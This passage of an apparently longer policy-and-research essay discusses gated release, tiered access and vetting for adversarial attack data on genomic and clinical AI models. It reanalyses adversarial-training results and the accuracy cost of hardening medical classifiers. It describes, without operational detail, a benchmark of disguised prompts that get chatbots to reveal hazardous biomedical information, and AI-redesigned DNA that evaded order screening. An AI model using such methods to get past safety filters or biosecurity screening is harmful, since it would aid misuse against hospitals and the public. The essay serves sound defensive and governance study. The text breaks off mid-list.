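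A dishonest person can also agree to the conditions of use in a few minutes. The conditions can only help if they deter some people who would have misused the files, and they do harm if they also deter people who would have used them well. Suppose 100 people are interested in a dataset, of whom 98 want to improve models and 2 want to attack them. If the conditions deter five of the first group and one of the second, they are worth having only if that one person would have done more harm than the other five would have done good.

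These numbers are invented, but they help show when conditions make sense. If the material is nearly harmless, stopping one attacker is not worth losing five useful researchers. If it could do great damage, stopping one attacker is easily worth that loss, but letting the other through is hard to accept. Advance notice and conditions of use are best suited to risks in between. Disagreements about this approach are often really about how dangerous the material is.

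The gate also gives the lab a record of who asked for the files. Researchers who publish files openly usually have at most a download count, and no way to contact the people who downloaded them. If laboratory experiments later showed that some of the altered sequences had lost their biological function, the lab could tell its users that those labels were wrong. If someone used the examples in an attack, investigators could start with the list, provided that the attacker had given a real name and had not got the files from somebody else. The list may be very short, since the dataset's page at one point showed only three downloads in the previous month.

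Conditions also set a norm, which is useful because many of the people who might misuse a dataset are not determined attackers. A student might test an example on a hospital's live system out of curiosity, or a small company might put the data into a diagnostic product without considering whether the labels are right. An explicit ban could stop either of them, and a university or employer could cite it if a member of staff ignored it. None of this requires the lab to take anyone to court, and how far it could do so is a separate legal question.

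Finally, other researchers can still check the work. Conditions of this kind slow them down slightly, but they get the same files the team used. They can recalculate the success rates, look for mislabelled sequences and test whether GenoAdv helps a model resist attack. They could do none of this if the team had published only its conclusions.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

Machine-learning researchers now also receive guidance on conditions of use when they submit papers. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, rejects papers submitted without its 16-question checklist. Researchers answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" to each question and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

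The eleventh question, headed "Safeguards", asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. The guidelines say that researchers should release high-risk models with safeguards that allow controlled use, "for example by requiring that users adhere to usage guidelines or restrictions" or by adding safety filters. The conference acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers do not need them, but it asks researchers to make a good-faith effort.

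The terms on GenoAdv fit this guidance closely. The checklist's section on the wider effects of research also lists gated release and "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as ways to limit harm. GenoArmory does both, although it gates the dataset but not the code. The checklist also supports the argument about checking the work. NeurIPS expects every paper to offer a reasonable way to reproduce its results, but allows researchers to limit access to a model, for example to registered users.

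However, the question on safeguards is easy to pass over. Researchers decide for themselves whether their release is high-risk, and "NA" means the paper poses no such risk. The conference says that "No" and "NA" are generally not grounds for rejection. The question also mentions data and models but not code. Someone who releases a program for attacking medical models, but no new dataset or model, could honestly conclude that the question does not apply.

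*Biosecurity-Aware AI* (Zhan, 2025) describes a tool for testing models that predict whether a change in a protein causes disease. Such a model scores the normal and altered protein sequences, and a larger difference between the scores counts as evidence of harm. The tool adds ten artificial embeddings to the front of both sequences and adjusts those embeddings until harmless variants look harmful to the model.

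Zhan tested four models, or families of models, on variants linked to two heart conditions. Their scores for separating harmful from harmless variants fell by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The smallest model's score, for example, fell from 0.78 to 0.68 on the arrhythmia data.

Zhan names "adversarial misuse" as a possible security risk in the checklist answer on wider effects. The answer on safeguards is "NA", on the grounds that the paper releases no high-risk models or datasets. The code is public, however, and another answer confirms that it includes the "attack pipelines". These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the safeguards question does not mention code and a risk can exist without being high. But a reader who saw only the safeguards answer would not learn that the release included a working attack.

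Zhan's answer of "NA" seems a reasonable judgment of the danger, given what the attack requires. Nobody could submit artificial embeddings as a sample, so an attacker would need to get inside the software that runs the model. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model's own parameters stay fixed during the attack. If they change too, the attacker would have to control the model itself, and someone with that much control would have simpler ways to falsify a diagnosis. However, the checklist did not require Zhan to explain the reasoning behind the answer.

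### A release with more than one set of terms

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, attach conditions to a different kind of attack material. Their benchmark of 480 prompts (24 scenarios, each written in 20 ways) tests whether chatbots reveal hazardous biomedical information when users disguise the request. The prompts ask for something a chatbot should refuse, whereas adversarial examples in the strict sense try to make a model misclassify an input. Publishing them raises the same problem, because a prompt that exposes a weak safeguard can also help someone get past it. Across five commercial systems, the share of responses that contained detailed technical information or worse ranged from 9.2% to 64.0%.

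According to its ethics statement, the benchmark is for research only, and users must agree to responsible-use terms before they can see the data, an arrangement much like GenoAdv's. But Zhu and colleagues also divide the material by how much harm it could do. They plan to release without restriction the scoring rules, the analysis code, the overall results, and versions of the scenarios and prompts in which placeholders replace the dangerous materials and procedures.

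The team treats the chatbots' answers similarly. After routine screening, it can generally share refusals and answers that contain only general concepts. It may need to redact answers with relevant technical details first, and it withholds complete procedures from unrestricted release. It can still publish the score for each answer without the text, so that other researchers can check the statistics.

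Researchers who need the original prompts or the most dangerous answers may apply for them. Zhu and colleagues say applicants should state their purpose, intended use, institution and plans for handling the data. Approved users should agree not to share the restricted material, a clearer rule than the one for GenoAdv. They may receive only the part their project needs. The team therefore chooses who can use this material, rather than releasing it to anyone who accepts the conditions.

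GenoAdv would be hard to divide in the same way. A prompt with its dangerous details removed still shows how the request was disguised, which is much of what a researcher wants to study. But a DNA sequence without its altered letters is no longer an adversarial example, and a developer cannot train a model on it. GenoArmory could have published the success rates without the sequences, but it had to either release each sequence whole or withhold it.

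## The case for vetting who may see the attack material

Zhu and colleagues plan a form of tiered access for their most dangerous prompts, in which only identified and vetted requesters can get the more sensitive material. GenoAdv's login gate collects contact details but leaves visitors to decide whether they qualify, whereas under tiered access someone else decides and can refuse them.

Supporters of vetting want it for only some attack material. They argue that some releases could do serious harm, that nobody can take a release back, and that the people who need the details for defence are sometimes few enough to contact directly.

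### Why some material might stay private

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished the hazards of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from those of a general idea. Under this distinction, researchers can publish the idea that a model can be fooled without publishing the data, which is the file of inputs that fool it. Biosecurity researchers now use Bostrom's term when they decide which files to withhold from a paper.

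Developers also can't undo an open release. Carter and Butchello wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They point out that once developers share every part of a model, they can't retrieve it, and some version will probably always be available. A team that starts with vetted access can still open the files to everyone later.

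Suppose a team thinks there is a one in twenty chance that its files are dangerous, and expects to know within a year. If it vets requests for that year, it loses whatever good the wider public would have done with the files, but if it publishes at once, it runs a one in twenty risk of the harm. Vetting is the better choice if the harm would be more than twenty times as large as the good lost. This holds only if the team will learn something by waiting and will open the files if they turn out to be safe. Without those conditions, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

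The public benefit of releasing attack files depends on who can use them for defence. A list of the dangerous orders that a screening system missed can help the company that maintains the system repair it. Hardly anyone else can use the list for protection, but an attacker could exploit it until the repair is finished. By contrast, anyone who builds a promoter classifier can train it on published adversarial examples. Vetting therefore makes most sense when a few known organizations control the vulnerable system, and less sense for diagnostic models, which many hospitals and university groups build or adapt for themselves.

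*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword and output filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. It therefore proposes vetting the users of biological AI tools through three tiers of identity checks, modelled on the checks banks make on customers to prevent money laundering.

### The Paraphrase Project

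The best-documented case of vetted disclosure in this area comes from Microsoft. In late 2023, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann began the Paraphrase Project. They found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some dangerous sequences redesigned with AI.

In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Horvitz describes how the researchers then treated the finding like a "zero-day", the computer-security term for a flaw that the people responsible for a system have had no time to fix. Such flaws usually stay confidential until a repair is ready. A small group at a workshop on AI and biosecurity learned of the problem first. Over the next ten months, the researchers worked in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and others to develop tests and repairs.

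Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) gives more detail about who was involved. Horvitz and Wittmann took the problem to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped lead the repair. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security executives, who pointed the team to the procedures of computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to serious software flaws. The list of contributors eventually grew to twelve people from eight organizations.

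The team's rule was to tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since it considered such people already close enough to the problem to include. Beal said "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them", but he saw no reason to make access easy for everyone else. The same rule suggests that a committee would achieve little by restricting access to an attack as quick to build as Krishnan and Rangarajan's.

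According to Horvitz, the team delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the repairs, though he doesn't say when that happened. The article appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, but Microsoft Research also lists a December 2024 preprint whose title refers to the work's "process, results, and recommendations". The general finding was therefore public about ten months before the journal article and roughly a year after the project began. In Bostrom's terms, the later restrictions protected the data after the idea was already public.

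In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) put four repaired tools through a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers conclude that the repaired tools work against the AI design tools in wide use, but expect this type of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. The results are encouraging but not an independent check, because the same team did this study and the earlier one.

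### How the journal and IBBIS handle requests

Before submitting the article, the team asked government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy specialists what it should publish. Some wanted the team to release everything so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted it to hold back details. The team published the article and restricted access to the sensitive data and code. The editors of *Science* accepted this, and Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

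The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, handles the requests. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most important software. Approved users must sign an agreement suited to what they receive, in which they promise not to disclose the material.

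The arrangement Horvitz and his colleagues made also lets IBBIS declassify material once the risk has subsided, and provides for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the files permanently. These provisions partly address the worry about temporary restrictions, though Horvitz does not say what evidence would justify declassification or who would have to request it.

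Wittmann and colleagues used the same system for the data behind their 2026 study. Neither they nor Horvitz reports how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long a decision takes. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the system gives legitimate researchers good access or whether hardly anyone uses it.

### Grading data and tools by risk

The Paraphrase team designed its arrangement for one study. In 2026, several groups proposed general rules so that researchers would not have to invent a new system each time.

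*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data belongs in the lowest level, BDL-0, and stays unrestricted. BDL-1 covers sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. BDL-2 and BDL-3 cover data that link viruses to properties such as the range of species they infect or how easily they spread. BDL-4 covers data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature.

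The controls become stricter at each level. At BDL-1 the data provider would manage and log access, at BDL-2 it would also accredit users' identities, and at BDL-3 somebody would have to approve the use. For the top two levels the proposal relies on trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and only checked results come out. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England through a system called OpenSAFELY.

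As evidence that data matter, Bloomfield and colleagues point to two large biological models whose developers left certain viral data out of the training. Both performed worse on virus-related tasks. They describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing. They also acknowledge a problem with one central assumption, that data about what viruses do will be the most dangerous kind, because some existing models predict how well a virus will fare from its sequence alone.

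They would apply the rules only to newly created data, and lift them for any pathogen causing a serious ongoing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* by an overlapping group, asks governments and funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess the restrictions regularly. In a memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) calls on the US government to build the infrastructure. It argues that a federal system could open up access to data now scattered among separate databases while securing the sensitive data.

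Carter and Butchello's framework covers AI tools rather than data. They grade each tool from 1 to 4 by how much it could help someone do harm, and match the checks to both the grade and the kind of access. Developers can hand over the full model or let people use it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use the hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
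| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

At the first step, a developer might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. The developer could confirm that someone has a reason for access by holding a video call, looking at an identity document or checking the person's publications. For a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello also want licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 to forbid any further sharing, and suggest requiring a real signature instead of a click.

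### Would attacks on classifiers be covered?

Most adversarial datasets for clinical and genomic classifiers would fall outside these proposals, which address concerns about pandemics and biological weapons, not misread scans or ECGs. GenoAdv's sequences concern promoters, protein binding and chemical marks, so they would almost certainly be BDL-0 and unrestricted under Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme.

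It is harder to decide whether to vet access to the trained models in a release. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool is a broad foundation model trained on large amounts of varied protein or DNA sequence. Some of the models that GenoArmory attacked fit that description. Their framework would require anyone who wanted a full copy to show who they were first. But the original developers had already published those models, so checks on GenoArmory's copies alone would achieve very little.

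Attack code fits the framework badly. Carter and Butchello define a biological AI tool as one trained on biological data, and a general procedure such as projected gradient descent has no training data. Someone could use it on a harmless classifier or on one that protects something important.

Carter and Butchello list evading pathogen detection and DNA-order screening among their misuse scenarios, and Bloomfield and colleagues assign BDL-2 to data that would teach a model how certain viruses evade diagnostics or detection. Under both schemes, attack material aimed at a system that detects pathogens could therefore qualify for restrictions because of its target, even if the method were ordinary.

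Clinical attack material would need its own scale, based on harms such as missed cancers or fraudulent claims, and the 2026 proposals don't include one. Access committees may control some of this material anyway, because patient privacy rules already restrict many collections of human genetic data. But those committees ask whether a release could expose a patient, which tells them little about whether it could help someone fool a diagnostic model.

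### Delay, discretion and unequal access

The most obvious drawback of vetting is delay. Bloomfield and colleagues favour restrictions but acknowledge problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees screen requests for human genetic data. Decisions can take months, some applicants have found them arbitrary or unclear, and applicants have little or no opportunity to appeal. The researchers therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals.

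Delay would be particularly harmful in research on adversarial examples, where outsiders have done much of the useful checking. A vetted researcher could do the kind of work that Athalye and colleagues did, but would have to describe it to a committee first and might need new approval to change the test after seeing the first results. Defenders of vetting can reply that the delay applies only to the most dangerous files. In the Paraphrase case, anyone can read the article, and Horvitz says approved researchers can replicate and extend the work.

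A committee also decides whether its critics can see the data. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS is an author of both the *Science* article and the 2026 follow-up, so a scientist who doubted the findings would have to request the data from an organization with a stake in them. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and expert reviewers may well welcome a challenge, but Horvitz mentions no deadline or appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues say that whoever enforces such rules should be neither hostile to scientists nor their patron, and they propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules in advance. Their proposal would leave less room for personal judgment, but it would require an act of Congress.

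Some researchers will find it harder to prove they are legitimate. Carter and Butchello report that the usual tests favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person to assess the evidence, because automated checks would miss unusual but honest cases. Another noted that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

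Carter and Butchello's main answer is the hosted service, which can widen access. A downloaded model is of little use to someone without the computing power or skill to run it, but a well-designed website can serve both a small clinic and a large university. The equivalent for attack material would be a service that runs hidden attacks on a model submitted by a hospital and returns only the score. The hospital would learn how fragile its model was without anyone being given the examples. But it couldn't use a score for adversarial training, so it would need either the files or a service that also did the retraining.

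Vetted users can leak files too, and a leaked file is as permanent as a published one. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracing leaks with hidden watermarks, such as the kind of codon swap that Kuleshov and colleagues used as an attack. This would cause problems for adversarial DNA, because the watermark might change how a model responds to the sequence. A trusted research environment avoids the problem by keeping the files in one place, but it is one of the most expensive options.

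### Who pays, and who bothers

One of Carter and Butchello's case studies gives some idea of the work and expense involved. They do not name the organization, but their description closely matches IBBIS when it was still planning its system. The organization had already spent staff time on the design and expected to spend more on checking each user. It also expected legal fees for data agreements and export control advice. It wanted templates and standard guidance, which would have spared it much of this work.

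Vetting requesters may take little time for a specialized dataset. GenoAdv's page once showed three downloads in a month, or 36 a year at that rate. If each request took one or two hours to check, the lab would spend 36 to 72 hours a year on them. Keeping someone available to do this for as long as the data exist is harder. Carter and Butchello warn that even simple registration can be difficult to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. The doctoral student who sets up the system will probably leave within a few years, and most laboratories have no endowment like Microsoft's to pay for a successor.

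Shared platforms could spread the cost, and Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for them. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is building managed access into its own pandemic-preparedness platform. A hospital network or a medical research funder might be well suited to run a similar service for clinical attack material, since either would already know many of the likely users.

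Academics have little reason to volunteer for the extra work. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees writes that it took years to persuade those committees to value open-source software. Most committees would still not regard a managed release as a comparable achievement. Most journals also require openly available data and tools. One US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that restricting its epidemic model had left it with very few places to publish. The agreement with *Science* shows that a leading journal can make an exception, but a less prominent team might find it harder to negotiate one.

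Current practice reflects these incentives more than risk. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and how much a tool could help with misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain. A single team that vets its users may therefore bear the whole burden of vetting while an attacker downloads something similar elsewhere. Supporters of vetting see this as a reason for common rules.

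## Whether published attack data makes models more robust

The main benefit claimed for releasing attack material is that developers can use it to make their models more robust. If the released files do little to help defenders, restricting them does little harm and the case for publishing them is weaker. The most direct test is in GenoArmory, where Luo and colleagues trained genomic models on GenoAdv and then attacked the models again.

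### How the team tested GenoAdv

The team hardened the same five models in two ways. As a baseline, it added adversarial examples from a single attack, TextFooler, to the training data. It compared this with the same training procedure using GenoAdv, which combines examples from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and FIMBA. It then attacked the hardened models with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), running each evaluation three times with different random seeds.

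Both training sets contain TextFooler examples, only GenoAdv contains BERT-Attack examples, and neither contains PGD examples. The PGD results therefore show whether training on GenoAdv helps against an attack that isn't in the dataset.

Luo and colleagues score the models by "defense success rate", which seems to be the share of a model's accuracy that survives an attack, so higher is better. They define it as the relative recovery in accuracy after a defence, but then a model with no defence should score zero. In their table, the undefended DNABERT-2 scores 7.63% against TextFooler, which is 100 minus the attack's success rate of 92.37%, and the other undefended scores follow the same pattern.

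### A gain of half a point

The paper gives a score for each of the 15 combinations of attack and model. The averages below are calculated from those scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on TextFooler examples | Trained on GenoAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 1.00% | 1.23% | 2.48% |
| PGD | 60.92% | 75.57% | 75.16% |
| TextFooler | 5.28% | 37.10% | 37.65% |
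| All three | 22.40% | 37.97% | 38.43% |

Adversarial training with TextFooler examples alone raised average accuracy under attack by more than 15 percentage points. Replacing those examples with GenoAdv added only another 0.47 points, and against PGD the average fell by 0.4 points.

GenoAdv did better in 12 of the 15 combinations and worse in three. If each result were a coin toss, 12 or more improvements would turn up about once in 57 tries, so there may be a real benefit. But the results aren't independent, because each hardened model appears in three of them. Eleven of the changes are also small, at under 2 points, and the reported variance between runs is up to 2%. The four larger changes are two gains and two losses.

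Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that training on GenoAdv improves performance by 34.71% over training on TextFooler examples. They do not explain how they calculated this figure, and at least two different methods give exactly that number.

- One uses only BERT-Attack and only the four models built as transformers, the design behind most language models. Their scores add up to 5.33 after training on TextFooler examples and 7.18 after training on GenoAdv, an increase of 34.71%.
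- The other takes the percentage change in the average score for each attack. These changes are a rise of 102.12% for BERT-Attack, a fall of 0.54% for PGD and a rise of 1.48% for TextFooler. Their average is 34.71% if the fall is mistakenly counted as a rise, and 34.35% if it is not.

Either way, the headline result depends almost entirely on BERT-Attack, which destroys nearly all of every model's accuracy however the model was trained. Percentage changes are misleading when the starting number is so small. For one version of the Nucleotide Transformer, the score against BERT-Attack more than tripled, from 0.21% to 0.69%. Out of 1,000 sequences the model normally classified correctly, it would still get about seven right under attack instead of two. For a later version, the score against PGD fell from 82.02% to 75.57%, which is a relative fall of only 8% but means about 65 fewer correct answers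 in 1,000. Averaging the percentage changes gives the gain of five far more weight than the loss of 65.

Measured on the overall average, the relative improvement from using GenoAdv is about 1.2%.

### When the attacker uses a different method

Adversarial training is of limited use if it protects a model only against the attack used in training. Training on TextFooler examples raised the average accuracy that survived PGD, an attack not used in training, from 60.9% to 75.6%. It hardly helped against BERT-Attack, even though BERT-Attack is more similar to TextFooler, as both replace pieces of the sequence. Even after training on GenoAdv, which includes BERT-Attack examples, the models kept only 2.5% of their accuracy under BERT-Attack.

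After training on TextFooler examples, HyenaDNA, the smallest of the five models, kept 84% of its accuracy under TextFooler and 86% under PGD, but less than 1% under BERT-Attack. A developer who tried only the first two attacks would wrongly think the model was robust.

Averaging over three attacks overstates a defence's strength, because an attacker can choose the most damaging one. Measured against the most damaging attack, GenoAdv raised the average remaining accuracy from at most 1.0% to at most 2.5%. The examples themselves may explain some of this failure, because an attack that changes a sequence heavily may also change its correct label.

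The choice of defence mattered more than the choice of examples. ADFAR, a method from language research that combines adversarial training with signals for detecting unusual inputs, had an average score of 42.3%. This was about 4 points above ordinary adversarial training with either set of examples. ADFAR did better against BERT-Attack and TextFooler but worse against PGD.

One of the largest improvements required no attack data. When the team stored DNABERT-2's numbers at lower precision, usually done to save memory, TextFooler's success rate fell from 92% to 20%. After training on GenoAdv instead, it was still 78%. Lowering the precision of the Nucleotide Transformer barely affected BERT-Attack, whose success rate stayed above 99%.

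The DNABERT-2 result should be tested against stronger attacks before anyone relies on it. With image models, rounding the pixel values stopped standard attacks but not those that Athalye and colleagues designed. TextFooler does not follow gradients, but it depends on precise scores for the importance of each piece of the input, and Luo and colleagues suggest that rounding disturbs those scores. An attacker who adapted TextFooler to the rounded model might do much better.

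### Fixed files and fresh examples

GenoAdv stays the same while a model trained on it changes. An invented example shows why this can matter.

Suppose a model scores a scan on three patterns with weights of 3, 1 and 1. An intact pattern adds its weight to the score, a disrupted one subtracts it, and a score above zero means disease. A diseased scan with all three patterns intact scores 5. An attacker who can disrupt one pattern picks the first, so the score falls to −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 and the model misses the disease.

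A developer then trains the model on a file of scans altered in this way, and the weights change to 1, 3 and 1. The scans in the file now score −1 + 3 + 1 = 3, so the model gets all of them right. But anyone who attacks the new model will disrupt the second pattern, and the score is again 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The model is therefore as vulnerable as before, even though it passes every test based on the old file.

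If the developer attacks the new model and trains on those examples as well, training pushes the model to spread its weight across the patterns. With three equal weights of 5/3, disrupting any one pattern leaves a score of 5/3, and the answer stays correct.

The same problem affects how researchers measure a defence. Luo and colleagues do not make clear whether they ran new attacks against each hardened model or reused examples made against the original one. If they reused examples, the real gains could be smaller than the reported ones.

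Krishnan and Rangarajan hardened their promoter classifier with new adversarial examples in each round of training. They attacked the current version, trained it on 25 to 60 of the resulting sequences with their original labels, and then attacked it again. Each batch was less than 0.2% of the training set. The retraining took little compute because it changed only the last part of the model, which turns the output of the pre-trained DNABERT-2 into a yes-or-no prediction. Accuracy on unaltered sequences stayed above 90%. The attack success rate rose at first and then fell.

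*Adversarial Genomic Sequences Could Evade Biosecurity Screening* (2026), a workshop paper on the same task, reports a less encouraging result. Ten rounds of training on new examples lowered attack success from about 40–45% to about 20–30%, a reduction of between a quarter and a little over half. This is a useful improvement, but a screening system that an attacker could still fool about one time in four would be too unreliable to depend on.

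The fall in the original project's attack success rate may not mean the model became more robust. The rate includes attacks that only lowered the model's confidence, so training that made the model more confident could reduce the rate without preventing any wrong answers. Krishnan and Rangarajan also tested the hardened classifier only against the kind of attack they had trained it on.

Fresh examples are not always better, either. FreeLB, another defence that Luo and colleagues tested, creates new perturbations throughout training. Its average score was 37.4%, slightly below the 38.0% for training on TextFooler examples. FreeLB did a little better against PGD and worse against TextFooler, probably because it makes small changes to the numbers inside the model, while TextFooler replaces whole pieces of the sequence. Fresh examples are likely to help most when they resemble what an attacker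 would submit.

The best comparison would train one genomic model on a fixed file of adversarial examples and another on fresh ones, using the same attack and the same amount of computing. Neither genomic team ran this comparison, so the advantage of fresh examples, though well supported in theory, is unmeasured for these models.

### What hardening costs a clinical model

Clinical researchers have had more success with fresh examples, but their hardened models often do worse on ordinary patients. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained models on five medical image tasks, using PGD to generate new attacks on the current model throughout training. They then tested the models with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, under the same limit on pixel changes. Ordinary models got almost nothing right, while the hardened ones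 got 57% to 74% right, depending on the task. But the hardened models lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

An experiment by Mouton and colleagues helps explain this loss. They took images that a model classified correctly and altered each one very slightly until the model gave a different, randomly chosen answer. They then labelled each image with that wrong answer and trained a new model only on these images. The whole training set would have looked mislabelled to a specialist, yet the new model classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it scored 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

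The faint patterns that the attack changed were the only consistent link between the altered images and their new labels, so they must carry real information about the diagnosis, at least in images from the same source. Adversarial training trains a model not to use these patterns because they are easy to manipulate, so the model loses that information.

Adversarial training can lower performance much more on one electrocardiogram dataset than on another. Wiedeman and Wang trained ensembles, groups of networks that average their answers, on two such datasets, one with single-channel recordings in four categories and the other with 12-channel recordings in nine. Adversarial training barely lowered performance on the first but lowered it by 22 points on the second. They suggest that the networks were too small to learn both the ordinary task and the more complicated boundaries that robustness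 requires.

The table compares ordinary and hardened models. The heart-trace figures are for PGD attacks at the second-weakest of the four strengths that Wiedeman and Wang tested. For images, accuracy under attack is given as a range across all five of Mouton and colleagues' tasks. The last column gives the calculated share of inputs that someone would have to attack before the hardened model made fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one.

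| Task | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 88.6% → 76.1% | about 0% → 57–74% | 14–18% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% → 72.6% | about 0% → 57–74% | 12–15% |
| Single-channel heart traces | 83.8% → 83.4% | 2.8% → 53.3% | 1% |
| 12-channel heart traces | 80.3% → 58.4% | 13.5% → 21.8% | 73% |

The break-even share is the fraction of inputs that must be under attack before hardening a model improves its overall accuracy. It equals the accuracy lost on unaltered inputs divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained under attack. For the 12-channel traces, that is 21.9 / (21.9 + 8.3), or about 73%. Hospitals don't expect anyone to tamper with that many of their recordings, so hardening this model in this way would lower its overall accuracy. For the single-channel traces, hardening would be worthwhile even if attacks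 were rare.

These shares apply only if all mistakes are equally serious and the attacker picks inputs at random. An attacker who wanted to hide a particular tumour or support a fraudulent insurance claim would choose the cases that mattered, and a hospital might then accept a larger loss of accuracy on unattacked images. But on accuracy alone, hardening the tissue model is justified only if at least one image in six or seven is attacked, and the share at most hospitals is probably far lower.

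The 12-channel result also shows a weakness in the GenoArmory score, which can improve when a model's ordinary accuracy falls. Accuracy under attack rose from 17% to 37% of ordinary accuracy, but much of that rise came from the drop in ordinary accuracy. The hardened ensemble classified only 8 more recordings in 100 correctly under attack, and 22 fewer without an attack. Luo and colleagues' defence tables don't give the hardened models' accuracy on unaltered sequences, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement from adversarial training comes from a similar drop.

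Hardening can also help when there is no attacker. Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with added noise, blur, compression and contrast changes, and the hardened models did better on four of the five tasks. On the retinal scans, accuracy rose from 28% to 61%. A hospital whose scanner produces noisier images than the training data might prefer the hardened model for this reason alone. However, the distortions were artificial, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and training an ordinary model on distorted images might have closed some of the gap. Robustness to noise matters for DNA models too, because sequences naturally contain sequencing errors and laboratory noise, as Yoo and colleagues point out.

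Other researchers have tried to make models robust with less loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a method tested on mammograms, chest X-rays and ultrasound. It trains a model to classify adversarial images correctly and to give similar answers for the original image, an adversarial version and a version with ordinary distortions. The researchers report better robustness than six other training methods while keeping high accuracy on unaltered images. But they used the same attack in training (7 steps) and testing (20 steps), so it is unclear how well the models would resist a different one.

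### Which files developers need

Mouton et al. and Martínez-Martínez et al. hardened their models with attack code and correctly labelled medical images. They ran new attacks during training, so they did not need a published file of adversarial examples, and a file made against another model could not have replaced those attacks. The code is therefore the most useful part of a release for developers who want to harden their own models. Code for attacks as well known as PGD is already available in public software libraries.

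A fixed file is still useful to a laboratory with little computing power. Luo and colleagues used four high-end processors for their experiments, but a small group could run GenoAdv's sequences through its own classifier with far less computing power than it would need to generate new ones. If the classifier failed on many of them, and the labels were right, the group would have found an important weakness. It would learn much less from a pass, because the sequences were made against other models.

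A shared file also lets researchers compare models on identical inputs, which may be a better use for GenoAdv than training. The released models can also help researchers check claims. An outside team could harden them with GenoAdv again, run new attacks, and report how accurate they remain on unaltered sequences, which would settle most of the doubts about the 34.71% figure.

Even a defence trained without attacks has to be tested with them. Wiedeman and Wang trained the networks in one ensemble to rely on different features of the heart trace, without using adversarial examples. This added about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and accuracy on unaltered 12-channel recordings stayed at 80.3%. Under attack, the ensemble was no more accurate than an ordinary one, but it marked far more of its wrong answers as uncertain. At the attack strength in the table, the share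 was 65%, averaged over possible cut-offs, compared with 27% for the ordinary ensemble. A clinic could send those recordings to a cardiologist, but the researchers could measure this benefit only by attacking both ensembles.

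## What a release adds to an attacker's means

The risk from a release depends on what it lets people do that they could not do before. Attack code is useful to attackers for the same reason it is useful to developers. But someone who wants to mislead a hospital's model may already have much of what the release offers, and also needs things that no release contains.

### Four conditions for harm

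To do harm by fooling a clinical or genomic model, someone needs:

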